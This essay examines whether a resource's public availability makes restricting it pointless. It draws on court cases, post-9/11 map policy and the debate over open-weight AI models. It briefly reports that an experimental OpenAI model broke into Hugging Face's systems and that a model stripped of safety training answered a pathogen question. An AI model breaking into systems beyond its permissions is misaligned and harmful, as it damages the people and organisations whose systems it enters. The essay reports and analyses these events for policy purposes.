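# Whether public availability of a resource makes restricting access to it pointless

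## What the argument says and when it is valid

The pointlessness argument is that restricting a resource burdens somebody and achieves nothing when the public can already use that resource or an equivalent. People argue in much the same way about maps, leaked secrets, genealogy databases, social media profiles and AI models, whether the restriction is a court order, a licence, a vetting procedure or a rule that binds one profession.

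An English privacy case contains an unusually clear statement of the argument. In January 2016 the Court of Appeal barred News Group Newspapers, publisher of the *Sun on Sunday*, from naming a married entertainer in a story about his sexual encounters. Eleven weeks later an American magazine named him, and the details spread across websites and social media. According to the UK Supreme Court's *PJS v News Group Newspapers Ltd* (2016), the publisher then argued that the information was in the public domain and that the injunction "served no useful purpose". The Court of Appeal agreed. One of Lord Justice Jackson's reasons was the general principle that courts should not make ineffective orders, and so should not "ban people from saying that which is common knowledge". The Supreme Court disagreed a month later and kept the injunction in place until trial.

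Written out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The restriction exists to prevent harmful use of the resource.
2. The public can already use the resource itself or an open substitute, meaning a resource anyone can use that would serve the same purpose.
3. Everyone whom the restriction stops will turn to what is open, and will do just as much harm with it.
4. A restriction that prevents none of what it exists to prevent is pointless.

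The argument concludes that the restriction is pointless. It is logically valid, meaning that if all four premises are true, the conclusion must be true. Premises 1, 3 and 4 are enough to entail the conclusion, and premise 2 matters only as evidence for premise 3. In practice, people tend to state premise 2, which is easy to check, and go straight to the conclusion.

### Two forms

In the equivalence form of the argument, restricting a particular copy of a resource is pointless because the public has an equivalent. In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews and fake news. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt a version of the model and published it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, report that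 the students wanted to show how easily a malicious actor could do the same, and that partial publication was therefore futile. The students' work directly showed that two capable graduate students could build a substitute. A spammer without their training would have found this harder, but may no longer have needed to build one after the students published theirs.

The equivalence form is now common in decisions about open-weight models, AI models whose learned parameters (the "weights") anyone can download and run. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI compared them with three open-weight models that were already available, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology deserves extra weight because a developer can do little about misuse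 after such a release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states the inference generally: a model that merely replicates capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere adds minimal risk. The condition "cheap and accessible" includes part of premise 3. The framework also warns that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm will follow, because other people can train the model further and remove its protections.

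In the other form of the argument, the same-resource form, barring one group from a resource is pointless because the public may use that same resource. The newspapers in the PJS case made this complaint, since their readers could find online what the papers could not print. People raise a similar complaint when a rule keeps police out of a genealogy database that any hobbyist can search.

The same-resource form of the argument involves only one resource, so people using it don't have to show that a substitute is good enough. They do have to show that the barred group would do with the resource only what everyone else already does. Printing a name for a national readership, for example, is different from looking it up. The Supreme Court majority thought the newspapers failed to meet this requirement. Lord Mance wrote that the online coverage was "not decisive", because the publisher meant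 to add extensively to the invasion of privacy, and in a "qualitatively different medium".

### What the argument takes for granted

Premise 3 combines four claims, each of which can be false even if the others are true: that would-be misusers know the open substitute exists, that they can use it as easily as the restricted resource, that it works as well for their purpose, and that it will still be available when they want it.

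While the injunction in the PJS case was under attack, the Mail Online, which was hostile to it, reported a survey in which 20 percent of the public already knew who the man was. Others said they knew how to find out. By those figures, most people did not yet know a fact that Lord Justice Jackson would soon call common knowledge.

Ease of use depends on friction, meaning the time, money, skill or knowledge a person needs to find and use something that is formally available. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hosting sites that take down an open-weight model. Copies survive elsewhere and a motivated person can get one, but many casual misusers face a significant barrier.

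Whether a substitute is as good depends on the use, as two cases in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) illustrate. If an open model gives out biological information that is already on Wikipedia, it only duplicates an existing risk. But Kapoor and colleagues found considerable added risk from faked sexual images, even though people could make them with Photoshop long before there were AI image generators. Once somebody has adapted an open image model to depict a specific person, people with no particular skill can produce the pictures much more easily than they could with Photoshop.

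On whether the availability would last, the entertainer's solicitor told the court that links were disappearing and that his client would become steadily harder to identify online. The Court of Appeal thought the effort to remove the material was hopeless, and the Supreme Court assumed that a significant amount of it would stay online for the foreseeable future. Downloaded model weights are a clearer case of lasting availability, because nobody can recall the copies.

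### Three aims a restriction may have

Premise 1, that the restriction exists only to prevent harmful use, is often false. A restriction's purpose may be to keep a secret, to make use harder, or to control what a particular user does, and public availability affects these purposes very differently.

The pointlessness argument is strongest, and seems hard to answer, when a restriction is meant to keep something secret. The British government tried to stop newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a memoir by Peter Wright, a former officer of the security service MI5. By the time the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, settled the matter in *Attorney General v Observer Ltd and ors* (1990), the book had been published in the United States and anyone who wanted a copy could get one. The Lords held that worldwide publication had destroyed any secrecy and that more reporting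 could do no further damage to the public interest, so the injunctions were unnecessary.

The same judgment left other restrictions in place. The *Sunday Times* had printed its first extract two days before the American publication, and the Lords made it account for the profits. They also held that members and former members of the security service owe the Crown a lifelong duty of confidence. That duty arises from their employment, so a reader in London with an imported copy never owed it.

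In PJS, the UK Supreme Court made a similar distinction between claims to confidentiality, which wide publication may well defeat, and claims to privacy, which also protect people against intrusion and distress. *The right to privacy in the internet age*, a note on the case from the Human Rights Law Centre, explains that the protection against intrusion can justify an injunction even after confidentiality has been lost. According to its own summary, the court asked whether the injunction could still serve a useful purpose, which is the same test the publisher used. The decision is therefore consistent with premise 4, since the judges accepted that a useless order should be lifted but found that this one served a purpose other than secrecy.

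A restriction meant to make use harder is an intermediate case. Whoever imposes it accepts that determined people will get through and hopes to stop or slow the rest. Controlled access, which means release to approved users on stated conditions, usually has this aim. A University of Washington team did something close to this with Grover, a model built to generate fake news so that researchers could study how to detect it. For some months, researchers had to email the team for the larger versions, and then the team released them to everyone. An open substitute weakens such a restriction, but knowing only that the substitute is public isn't enough to tell whether it removes nearly all of the restriction's effect or very little.

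### The arithmetic of making misuse harder

It helps to write the quantities down. Let N be the number of would-be misusers. Let p_R be each one's chance of success with the restricted resource, p_S the chance with the open substitute, and p_0 the chance with neither. Let s be the share who switch to the substitute when the restriction shuts them out. Without the restriction, N × p_R of them succeed. With it, the switchers succeed at the rate p_S and the others at the rate p_0. The difference is what the restriction prevents:

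harm averted = N × [p_R − (s × p_S + (1 − s) × p_0)]

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a resource. Each has a 2% chance of causing harm with it (p_R), a 1% chance with an open substitute (p_S) and a 0.2% chance with neither (p_0). If access is restricted, 40% switch to the substitute (s). Without the restriction, the expected number of harms is 20. With it, the 400 people who switch cause 4 expected harms and the other 600 cause 1.2, for a total of 5.2. The restriction therefore prevents 14.8 expected harms, even though 400 people use the substitute.

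We can also get the same answer from uplift, the improvement in a person's performance at a task from having a given tool. The restricted resource raises the success rate from 0.2% to 2%, which means 18 extra harms across 1,000 people. With the resource restricted, the substitute still raises the rate by 0.8 percentage points for 400 people, which adds 3.2 harms. The restriction therefore prevents a net 14.8 harms.

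With these numbers, the pointlessness argument holds only if everyone switches and the substitute is just as good (s = 100% and p_S = p_R), in which case the restriction averts no harms. If all 1,000 misusers switch to a substitute half as good, the restriction still averts 10 harms. If the substitute is just as good but only 40% switch, it averts 10.8. The restriction causes 10 extra harms if everyone switches to a substitute that serves their purpose better than the withheld resource, with p_S at 3%.

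For someone deciding whether to release a resource, the same quantity is the marginal risk, meaning the risk the release adds beyond a stated baseline state of the world. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with absolute risk, the total. In the example, the absolute risk after release is 20 harms. The marginal risk is 14.8 harms if the baseline is a world that already has the substitute, but 18 if the baseline is a world with neither the resource nor the substitute, because 2 of the 20 harms would happen regardless. The choice of baseline becomes contentious once companies start using their competitors' models as the baseline. The general approach is less contentious, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of greater AI openness should be judged as marginal risk.

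The formula is a simpler version of ones that risk analysts already use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. It estimates the risk without AI first, then what AI adds. The formula here assumes that each person makes one attempt and that every success does equal damage. It also holds N fixed, although an easy tool may attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

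A more important complication is that people who switch are probably not a random sample. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that those who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but unable to discover it for themselves. Withholding the resource from an expert changes little, because the expert has a good alternative, and someone with no skill fails with or without it. The formula still holds if p_S is the success rate among those who switch and p_0 is the rate among those who do not, but then nobody can estimate either by testing average people. This matters for experiments such as RAND's comparison of attack planners with and without a chatbot, which can measure success rates for the kind of people who took part but reveal much less about s.

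The result is also better stated as a number of harms than as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The 74% cut in harm in the example sounds impressive, but the percentage would be the same if N were 10.

A restriction that averts harm may still not be worth having, because it also falls on legitimate users, and their losses must be subtracted from its benefit. Staying with invented numbers, suppose each harm costs £100,000, so that averting 14.8 of them is worth £1.48 million. If the restriction costs 50,000 honest users £40 each in delay and worse tools, they lose £2 million, and it does more damage than good. It would still be wrong to call the restriction pointless, because it does avert harm. Neither of the two frameworks closest to this formula includes the subtraction.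 Kapoor and colleagues say that theirs has no mechanism for trading benefits against marginal risk, and Shevlane and Dafoe leave the non-security benefits of publication out of theirs.

The open substitute also affects how much a restriction harms honest users. If the substitute is good enough for every misuser, it is probably good enough for many honest users, who then lose little. Someone who claims that a restriction stops no misuser but seriously hampers legitimate work needs to explain why legitimate users cannot switch too. Sometimes they can't, for instance because an employer or a regulator forbids them to use the substitute.

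This applies only to restrictions meant to prevent harmful use. Peter Wright's duty of confidence did not depend on how many people could buy his book, so s and p_S are irrelevant to whether he owed it.

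## The case that restriction adds nothing

Besides showing that something is public, people who argue well that restricting it is pointless check whether the public version would be as useful to a misuser and how much the restriction hinders everyone else. US officials needed to answer both questions after September 11, 2001, when federal agencies began taking maps, charts and aerial images off the web in case terrorists were using them.

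### Maps after September 11

The agencies had acted quickly and without much guidance. Two of the government's main map-makers, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the US Geological Survey, then asked RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, how much the published data could help an attacker. *Mapping the Risks* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) proposed three filters, applied in order. An official first considers whether the data would be useful for choosing a target or planning an attack. If so, the official checks whether the data are unique, or whether an attacker could get the same information from other sources or by looking on the ground without much risk of getting caught. If there are ready alternatives, the security benefit of restricting the data "may be minimal or nonexistent". If the data are both useful and unique, the official weighs the benefits of restriction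 against its drawbacks for society.

To learn what attackers need, the team devised hypothetical attacks on infrastructure, military sites and cultural targets and estimated the damage from each. They concluded that information for choosing and locating a target is abundant, but information for planning the attack, such as a plant's internal layout or current security routine, is scarce. Attackers would mostly get this planning information from engineering textbooks, people who know the industry or visits to the site.

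The team then searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes, offices and initiatives that published geospatial data (data tied to places on the earth). From these they picked the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information and studied them more closely. They also sampled more than 300 nonfederal sources, including companies, universities, local governments and private citizens with websites.

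Fewer than 6% of the 629 datasets (at most 37) looked useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1% (at most 6) looked both useful and unique. The team found none that an attacker would have needed. Agencies had already withdrawn the useful and unique datasets or put them behind passwords.

These figures are often good evidence that restricting a map would achieve nothing, but mostly because the map failed the usefulness filter rather than because it was available elsewhere. At least 592 of the 629 datasets failed that filter, so restricting them would have been pointless even if no other copy existed. Open substitutes made the difference for at most 37 datasets.

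RAND also described how terrorists can usually choose among many targets and methods, so if they lack the details for one plan, they can change it to suit the information they have. This supports the pointlessness argument more than the existence of duplicate maps does. Withholding data about one site may protect that site without making the country safer, because the attacker can pick another unless the defender closes every relevant source.

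The researchers wrote that they could not conclude whether federal data gave attackers a special benefit. They searched nonfederal sources less thoroughly than federal ones. They left out information that someone might create by combining datasets, though they acknowledged that an attacker could gain more from the combination than from the separate datasets. They also made an exception for data revealing weaknesses that are not obvious, such as a choke point in a power grid. Some of the nonfederal substitutes were derived from federal data, so if an agency stopped publishing, there might eventually be fewer substitutes than the researchers had counted.

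Restricting geospatial information would also hurt its honest users. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004), a shorter summary of the project, mentions the boating, fishing and oil industries, which need accurate nautical charts, and emergency services, which need current maps. People who live near a chemical plant or a gas pipeline also have reasons to know where it is. Nobody had a good estimate of how much these uses were worth, but they clearly had some value, so a restriction with no security benefit would do more harm than good.

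### The rule that agencies adopted

A year later the filters became official advice. The Federal Geographic Data Committee's *Guidelines for Providing Appropriate Access to Geospatial Data* (2005) set out a decision tree of fourteen steps for any organisation that was worried about publishing its data. An organisation that got the data from someone else follows the originator's instructions and stops there. One that produced the data itself keeps a record of its reasoning and answers three questions:

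- Step 4: Are the data useful for selecting a target, or for planning and carrying out an attack?
- Step 5: Is the information unique to these data?
- Step 6: Do the security costs of publishing outweigh the benefits to society?

If the answer to any of the three questions is no, the organisation goes to step 7, "Safeguarding is not justified." If all three answers are yes, it considers whether it can alter the data to make them safe but still useful, for example by lowering the resolution of a photograph or removing the names of security staff. If it has the authority to alter the data, it does so and asks the questions again about the altered version. If alteration won't work, it may restrict access, provided that it has the legal authority or can get permission.

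Step 5 states the pointlessness argument as an instruction. When sensitive information is readily available from observation or open sources, the Committee wrote, "efforts to safeguard the information are unlikely to reduce vulnerabilities or be effective." Its examples are persuasive. Experts generally agree that attackers visit their targets, and any visitor can see the layout of a bridge or a water tower, so withholding the layout is unlikely to help. The same is true of leaving police stations off an online map, since the public has to know where they are and the telephone directory lists them. The Committee reminded agencies to consider older material too, since a facility built thirty years ago appears in thirty years of maps and images. It also warned that security advisers tend to overestimate the risk from geospatial data and are unlikely to consider how much is available elsewhere.

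The weakness of step 5 is that it allows only a yes or no answer. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, a "no" assumes that every would-be misuser switches to the open substitute and does just as well with it. That is about right for a water tower, which can be seen from the road. But the Committee's definition of open-source information also covers material that costs money or has only limited public distribution, and its list of places to check includes libraries and archives. A drawing in one archive is a much poorer substitute than a view from the road, and an official has only the word "readily" as a guide for distinguishing them.

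People who use this argument tend to omit the Federal Geographic Data Committee's qualification that safeguarding data works only if everyone who holds similar information also safeguards it. The Committee therefore recommended that organisations consult one another. The qualification supports the argument that restriction is pointless when one agency acts alone, but the argument is much weaker when ten agencies act together. If each of the ten publishes because the other nine do, they jointly create the availability that each uses to justify publishing.

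The tree has lasted for two decades. The National Academies' *Geospatial Data Governance Policies and Procedures* (2025), a guide for airports, reproduces an adapted version and suggests that airports could adopt a similar process for their own data.

### Spycatcher

British judges took longer to work through the same reasoning in a case about secret information. In June 1986 the *Observer* and the *Guardian* reported some of the contents of Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, which the government was then trying to block in the Australian courts. According to the Attorney General's chronology in Hansard (1991), the record of proceedings in Parliament, he obtained a temporary injunction against both papers on 11 July 1986.

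Even then, as the Cambridge lawyer D.G.T. Williams noted, many of Wright's allegations had been in print before. The Crown answered that they carried a special authenticity when they came from a former MI5 officer. This was reasonable, because a rumour in an old book is not an equal substitute for the same story from a man who was there.

That answer no longer held after July 1987, when the memoir itself was published in the United States and British readers could get Wright's own words. A majority of the House of Lords still kept the temporary injunction in force on 30 July, about two weeks later, in *Attorney General v Guardian Newspapers Ltd (No.1)* (1987). Such an order preserves a claim until trial, and lifting it would have given the newspapers much of what the trial was supposed to decide.

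In October 1988, after the trial and the appeals, the House of Lords refused to make the ban permanent because the secrecy it was meant to protect had gone. The Attorney General told Parliament that the judges had refused "solely due to wide publication of the book abroad" (Hansard, 1988). He said the courts would otherwise have restrained what Lord Keith called Wright's "heinous treachery".

The newspapers had meanwhile challenged the temporary injunctions at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the Court accepted the injunctions before 30 July 1987, when the book's contents were still largely secret. It held that from that date they violated the newspapers' freedom of expression, because American publication had destroyed the confidentiality. The government still had other aims, such as deterring other officers from writing memoirs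 and showing foreign partners that MI5 could keep secrets. The Court did not think these aims justified stopping newspapers from reporting what was already available.

The ruling was divided, although the press, including the Los Angeles Times in *Newspapers Upheld in Spy Memoir Case* (1991), typically treated it as a plain victory over government secrecy. One judge complained, in a partly dissenting opinion reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, that it was somewhat inconsistent to find the same restrictions partly lawful and partly not. But the division supports the pointlessness argument, because the newspapers and the injunctions were essentially the same in the lawful and unlawful periods, and the main thing that changed was whether the public could get the book.

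The burden of proof also mattered. According to Statewatch's *Freedom of expression* (1992), the Court had to decide whether the restrictions were necessary in a democratic society. A government that must prove necessity will lose if its order does almost nothing, but it might win if the newspapers had to prove that the order did nothing at all. The map guidelines also keep data public unless an agency can justify restricting them.

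The outcome is somewhat uncomfortable, since Wright's side defeated the ban by publishing where English courts could not stop them. A defender of the argument can admit this, because whether someone behaved badly in making a secret public is a separate question from whether an injunction can still keep it secret.

### Open-weight models

The debate about open-weight AI models grew out of a similar demand for comparison with what was already available. In October 2023 researchers at MIT reported that open language models could give out information useful for making pandemic pathogens, and they recommended stopping the spread of such models' weights. They had not checked how much of this information was already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues call the study a cautionary tale. In later trials by RAND and OpenAI, people with a language model did not do significantly better than people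 with only the internet.

In February 2024, while the US government was gathering comments on whether and how to regulate open models, Kapoor and colleagues published a framework for measuring marginal risk. An analyst who wants to show that open models make some misuse worse should take six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
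3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, compared with closed models or older technology.
5. Assess how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They took this structure from threat modelling in computer security, where engineers list who might attack a system and how. Although it did not come from the map study, steps 2 and 4 serve the same purpose as the uniqueness filter. The steps on defences go further than the map procedure. An email filter, for instance, may catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it. An open model could then increase the number of attempted frauds without much increasing the number of victims, even if it wrote phishing messages better than any older tool.

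Kapoor and colleagues then applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, each about a different misuse, including phishing, disinformation, biological weapons and voice-cloning scams. The analysis was incomplete in six of the seven. They concluded that the studies were not enough on their own to show that open models had increased the risk to society, but stressed that this did not make the studies wrong.

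This result is weaker than the pointlessness argument needs. A finding that most studies didn't measure marginal risk leaves open whether that risk is zero or large. The paper did shift the burden of proof. Anyone who wanted to restrict open models now had to show that a model's answer to a dangerous question made a difference, not just that the model would give one. The framework spread quickly, and by May *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the report of a conference at Columbia University, was already summarising all six steps.

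One of the paper's worked examples shows how soon such a finding can go out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because attackers had long had good tools for this, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that any malicious user had succeeded with an open one. In the summer of 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* described AI systems as very good at hacking, perhaps superhuman, and reported that the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Kapoor and colleagues had warned against treating low marginal risk today as proof that there would be none later.

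### A ban binds only the law-abiding

Another argument that restriction adds nothing is that only law-abiding people will comply. In July 2026, some US officials were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, which many American companies use. Opponents adapted an old slogan from the gun debate, saying that when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI.

Much of the case against a ban was about the harm it would do to legitimate users. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites a letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies. In a survey of founders in Y Combinator's network, nearly half of those who responded used open-weight models to power their products. The signatories said a ban would amount to a "tax on intelligence" that their foreign competitors would not have to pay. The Atlantic Council also describes how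 an experimental OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face wanted AI help with the forensic work, but the hosted models it tried blocked the task, so it ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines. A ban would have denied Hugging Face that model without hindering the attacker.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng on the problem of enforcement. Peng says that once a developer publishes a model's weights, they spread around the world in minutes. A US ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers from using the weights, because they would obey it, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them."

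Peng has support from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops closed models. In a statement for the company, Amodei wrote that open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones because nobody can easily monitor their use or withdraw them. He still thought that banning US businesses from using them would do nothing about this risk, because the bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He added that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, and Anthropic is one of those companies. He proposed instead that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, undergo mandatory safety testing before release.

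Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, replied to Peng in August 2026. He accepts that some people will break the law, and says that governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child pornography anyway. His better point is that people get models through companies that a US ban can reach. They download a model from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A banned model would still be available where people now buy stolen card numbers, but most ordinary companies and users would stay away from it.

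This is a real answer to the slogan, because even if a ban binds only the law-abiding, they include the hosting sites and cloud companies that many lawbreakers depend on. Neither Peng nor MacCarthy estimates how many would-be misusers depend on these companies, which would settle the matter.

How much a restriction adds probably varies a great deal with the size of the model. Someone who needs rented servers to run a very large model has to deal with a cloud company. But Kapoor and colleagues noted that many prominent image generators run on a phone or a laptop, and concluded that preventing their spread was generally not feasible. They thought it was feasible to act against the distribution of versions specially adapted to make sexual images of real people. So even where Peng is right about the general model, restricting a particular version may still do some good.

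MacCarthy's comparison with guns is less helpful. Seizing a gun leaves one fewer gun, but a deleted copy of a model can be replaced for free from any other copy. Child pornography is a closer comparison, because those files are also free to copy. But governments would have good reason to ban them even if the ban had no effect on supply, since each viewing wrongs the child, whereas running a language model does not in itself wrong anybody.

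MacCarthy also tries to show how dangerous the models are. He reports that a researcher asked an open-weight model, with its safety training removed, how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and that the model answered. He doesn't say whether the answer was correct or whether the researcher could have found it with a search engine, which is the mistake Kapoor and colleagues had complained of two years before.

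The two men disagree less about foreign misusers than they seem to. MacCarthy agrees that US law cannot easily reach offshore facilities, and he proposes an agreement with China, using access to the American market as leverage. The legal means are unsettled even within the United States. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that the United States has no legal tools for regulating weights once someone has published them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control of weights on publication, but thinks export controls can still work if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

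## The case that availability comes in degrees

MacCarthy expected most companies and users to stay away from a banned AI model even if criminals went on trading it. This fits a broader view that "public" covers very different degrees of availability. A criminal conviction is public whether the only record of it is a paper file in one county courthouse or it is the first thing an employer sees after searching the person's name online. Many more people will learn of it in the second case, so a rule that keeps the conviction out of search results can make a large difference even though the record remains legally public.

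In the earlier formula, this claim is about s, the share of people who switch to the open substitute, and p_S, their chance of success with it. Someone who knows only that the substitute is public doesn't know either number.

### Practical obscurity

Lawyers call the courthouse file's protection practical obscurity, meaning that the information is legally public but hard to find or assemble. The Society of American Archivists traces the term to the 1989 US Supreme Court case *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*.

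A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee, a group that defends journalists' legal rights, had asked the FBI for Charles Medico's criminal record. According to Middle Tennessee State University, a state crime commission had linked him to a business dominated by crime figures. The FBI held such records, known as rap sheets, on some 24 million people. They listed arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. FIRE's *United States Department of Justice et al. v. Reporters Committee* explains that the FBI compiled them from information supplied by local, state and federal police. The FBI released the files on Medico's brothers after they died but refused to release his.

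The Court ruled unanimously against the journalists. They could question what privacy was left to protect, since much of what a rap sheet contains is already public somewhere, in a police blotter or a court file. But Justice Stevens distinguished the records that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country from a computerised summary held in one place. The summary threatened Medico's privacy in a way the scattered records did not. He also pointed out that if the contents had been freely available, nobody would have needed the Freedom of Information Act to get them.

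The ruling rested on more than obscurity. The Court found that the privacy interest was at its strongest and that the public interest was at its weakest, because a private citizen's rap sheet reveals little about what the government is doing. Schulz, in *U.S. Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, considers this narrow idea of the public interest significant in its own right. The Court decided only that the FBI need not hand over the compiled record. The courthouse files stayed open, so a reporter with enough time could still collect Medico's record piece by piece.

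Search engines now let people find much of the information they once had to travel to see, but information online can still be hard to find or understand. In *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013), Woodrow Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman proposed that it is obscure to some degree if a search doesn't turn it up, a password or similar barrier restricts access, it doesn't identify the person, or an outsider can't make sense of it. Suppose somebody writes a blog under a first name, keeps it out of search engines and fills it with private jokes. Anyone can read it, but a stranger would probably never find it and would learn little if they did.

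In an essay for the *Atlantic* the same year, Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger conceded that a competent and determined searcher can always find the information, but argued that the effort deters everyone else. Hartzog later criticized the word "public" itself in *The Public Information Fallacy* (2019), where he found that it has no settled definition in law. Some people use it for anything anyone could in theory obtain, others for whatever the state has designated as public, and others for whatever isn't private. So a company that defends its use of data by calling them public may be assuming what is in dispute.

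This is a good objection to anyone who moves straight from premise 2 of the pointlessness argument to its conclusion, but it doesn't show that any particular restriction works. For that, somebody still has to find out how many people the remaining effort would stop. (Helen Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from, supplies an objection that doesn't depend on effort at all.)

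### Accessible only in theory

The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's freedom of information regulator, advises public authorities on requests for information that may already be public. Its guidance, *Information in the public domain*, counts information as being in the public domain only if it is "realistically accessible" to an average person interested enough to run simple, general searches. Information that people must pay for can still qualify, as death certificates do because anyone may buy a copy, but a fee high enough to deter people might rule it out.

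The test comes from a 2001 case about two boys convicted of murder. Before their release, the Attorney General obtained an order against publishing anything that could reveal where they were, except information already in the public domain. The *Manchester Evening News* then printed new details. The court considered whether readers could have found these in a specialised statistical volume in public libraries or on a government website. The judge decided that this access was "theoretical" because a reader would have needed background knowledge and persistence, and even the well-resourced national newspapers seemed not to have known about the sources.

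Information can also stop being public. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, kept records of doctors' removal from the medical register public for ten years. When someone later asked for the decision in one such case, a tribunal held that the decision's earlier publication was irrelevant because the public could no longer get it.

The test's weakness is that it relies on the average person. That standard suits a newspaper, whose readers are mostly average people, but it is a poor one for a threat that comes from a few obsessive people. Someone who had spent years hunting for the two released prisoners would have had the persistence that the judge thought the public lacked, so the average reader's ignorance was no guide to what that person could find. The order was still useful because it avoided giving the details to everyone else.

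The ICO generally holds that information already public tends to reduce the harm from releasing more. It makes an exception for the mosaic effect, where a harmless fact becomes harmful in combination with others. In 2017 a tribunal let the Ministry of Defence withhold the number and base of the drones it was using against Islamic State, although the ministry had released similar information before. It accepted that the enemy could combine these details with what was already known to work out the air force's day-to-day capabilities. In a case like this, public availability strengthens the argument for a restriction, because the last missing fact is more useful to an adversary who already has the others.

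### Reports and official confirmation

A reader may also find information easily and still not know whether to believe it. The ICO describes a request to the Metropolitan Police for Special Branch files on the National Front, a far-right party. In a BBC documentary, former officers had already talked about infiltrating the party, and the police had issued a press release about the programme. The police still refused to confirm or deny that they held any files. In 2021 the Upper Tribunal upheld the refusal because official confirmation is "qualitatively different" from a credible report by someone else.

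The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), about a much more widely reported fact. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation into his treatment at a secret CIA prison. Journalists had long reported that the prison was in Poland, and the European Court of Human Rights had found in 2014 that it was, but the US government had never confirmed it. Justice Breyer's opinion held that the government could keep the contractors from confirming the location, because their word would amount to confirmation by the CIA. Foreign intelligence services cooperate on the understanding that the CIA will keep their help secret, and an official admission would break that understanding even if it told the public nothing new.

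Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Sotomayor. He thought judges should not pretend to be ignorant of what they know as citizens, and he suspected the government mainly wanted to avoid further embarrassment.

Breyer makes two arguments. The first is that press reports are an inferior substitute for confirmation because confirmation removes doubt. The Crown made the same argument early on about Peter Wright's allegations. It gets weaker as the evidence improves, and little doubt can remain after a court has made a formal finding. The second is that if the CIA breaks a promise to a foreign service, the service learns that the CIA doesn't keep its word, even if newspapers have already printed the story. This argument would hold even if everyone already knew where the prison was, but it depends on accepting the government's own prediction of how its partners would react.

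### The PJS injunction

In the PJS case, everyone involved accepted that a curious person could probably find the entertainer's name online. They disagreed about whether that made the injunction useless.

One of the people he had slept with had taken steps to get the story published in the United States. His solicitors persuaded the American magazine to limit it to the print edition and block online readers outside the country. But similar articles soon followed in Canada and Scotland, and fairly obvious Twitter hashtags led people to the name. The *Sun* asked its readers to write to their MPs to "help end the farce".

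Under the Human Rights Act, an English court may stop publication before trial only if the claimant is likely to win a permanent ban at trial. It must also consider how far the material has become available to the public. The Court of Appeal thought the entertainer would probably still prove an invasion of privacy but would no longer get a ban. The UK Supreme Court disagreed by four votes to one.

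The majority first held that the Court of Appeal had misread the Act as giving freedom of expression extra weight against privacy, when neither right has priority. The Court of Appeal had also found a "limited public interest" in the story, but Lord Mance held that a celebrity's sex life has none in the legal sense, however much people want to read about it. Because the case for publication was so weak, the injunction was worth keeping even if it protected the family only a little.

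Lord Mance distinguished secrecy from intrusion. He thought that counting how many people know a private fact may settle a claim about secrecy, but misses the distress people suffer each time a newspaper repeats the fact. He relied on a 2011 case about a footballer whom tens of thousands of people had named online and whom an MP had then named in Parliament. The judge, Mr Justice Tugendhat, said that an order meant to preserve a secret would have failed, but that this order was meant to prevent harassment and could still stop newspapers from taunting the footballer and his family.

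Lord Neuberger noted that, according to claims before the court, at least 75% of the population still did not know who the man was. He nevertheless thought the claim to secrecy had probably failed, since so many people knew and so many others knew how to find out. He added that as long as the injunction stood, search engines serving England and Wales ought to keep the story out of results for the man's name. If the court lifted the injunction, anybody who looked him up for an unrelated reason would see prominent links to the story.

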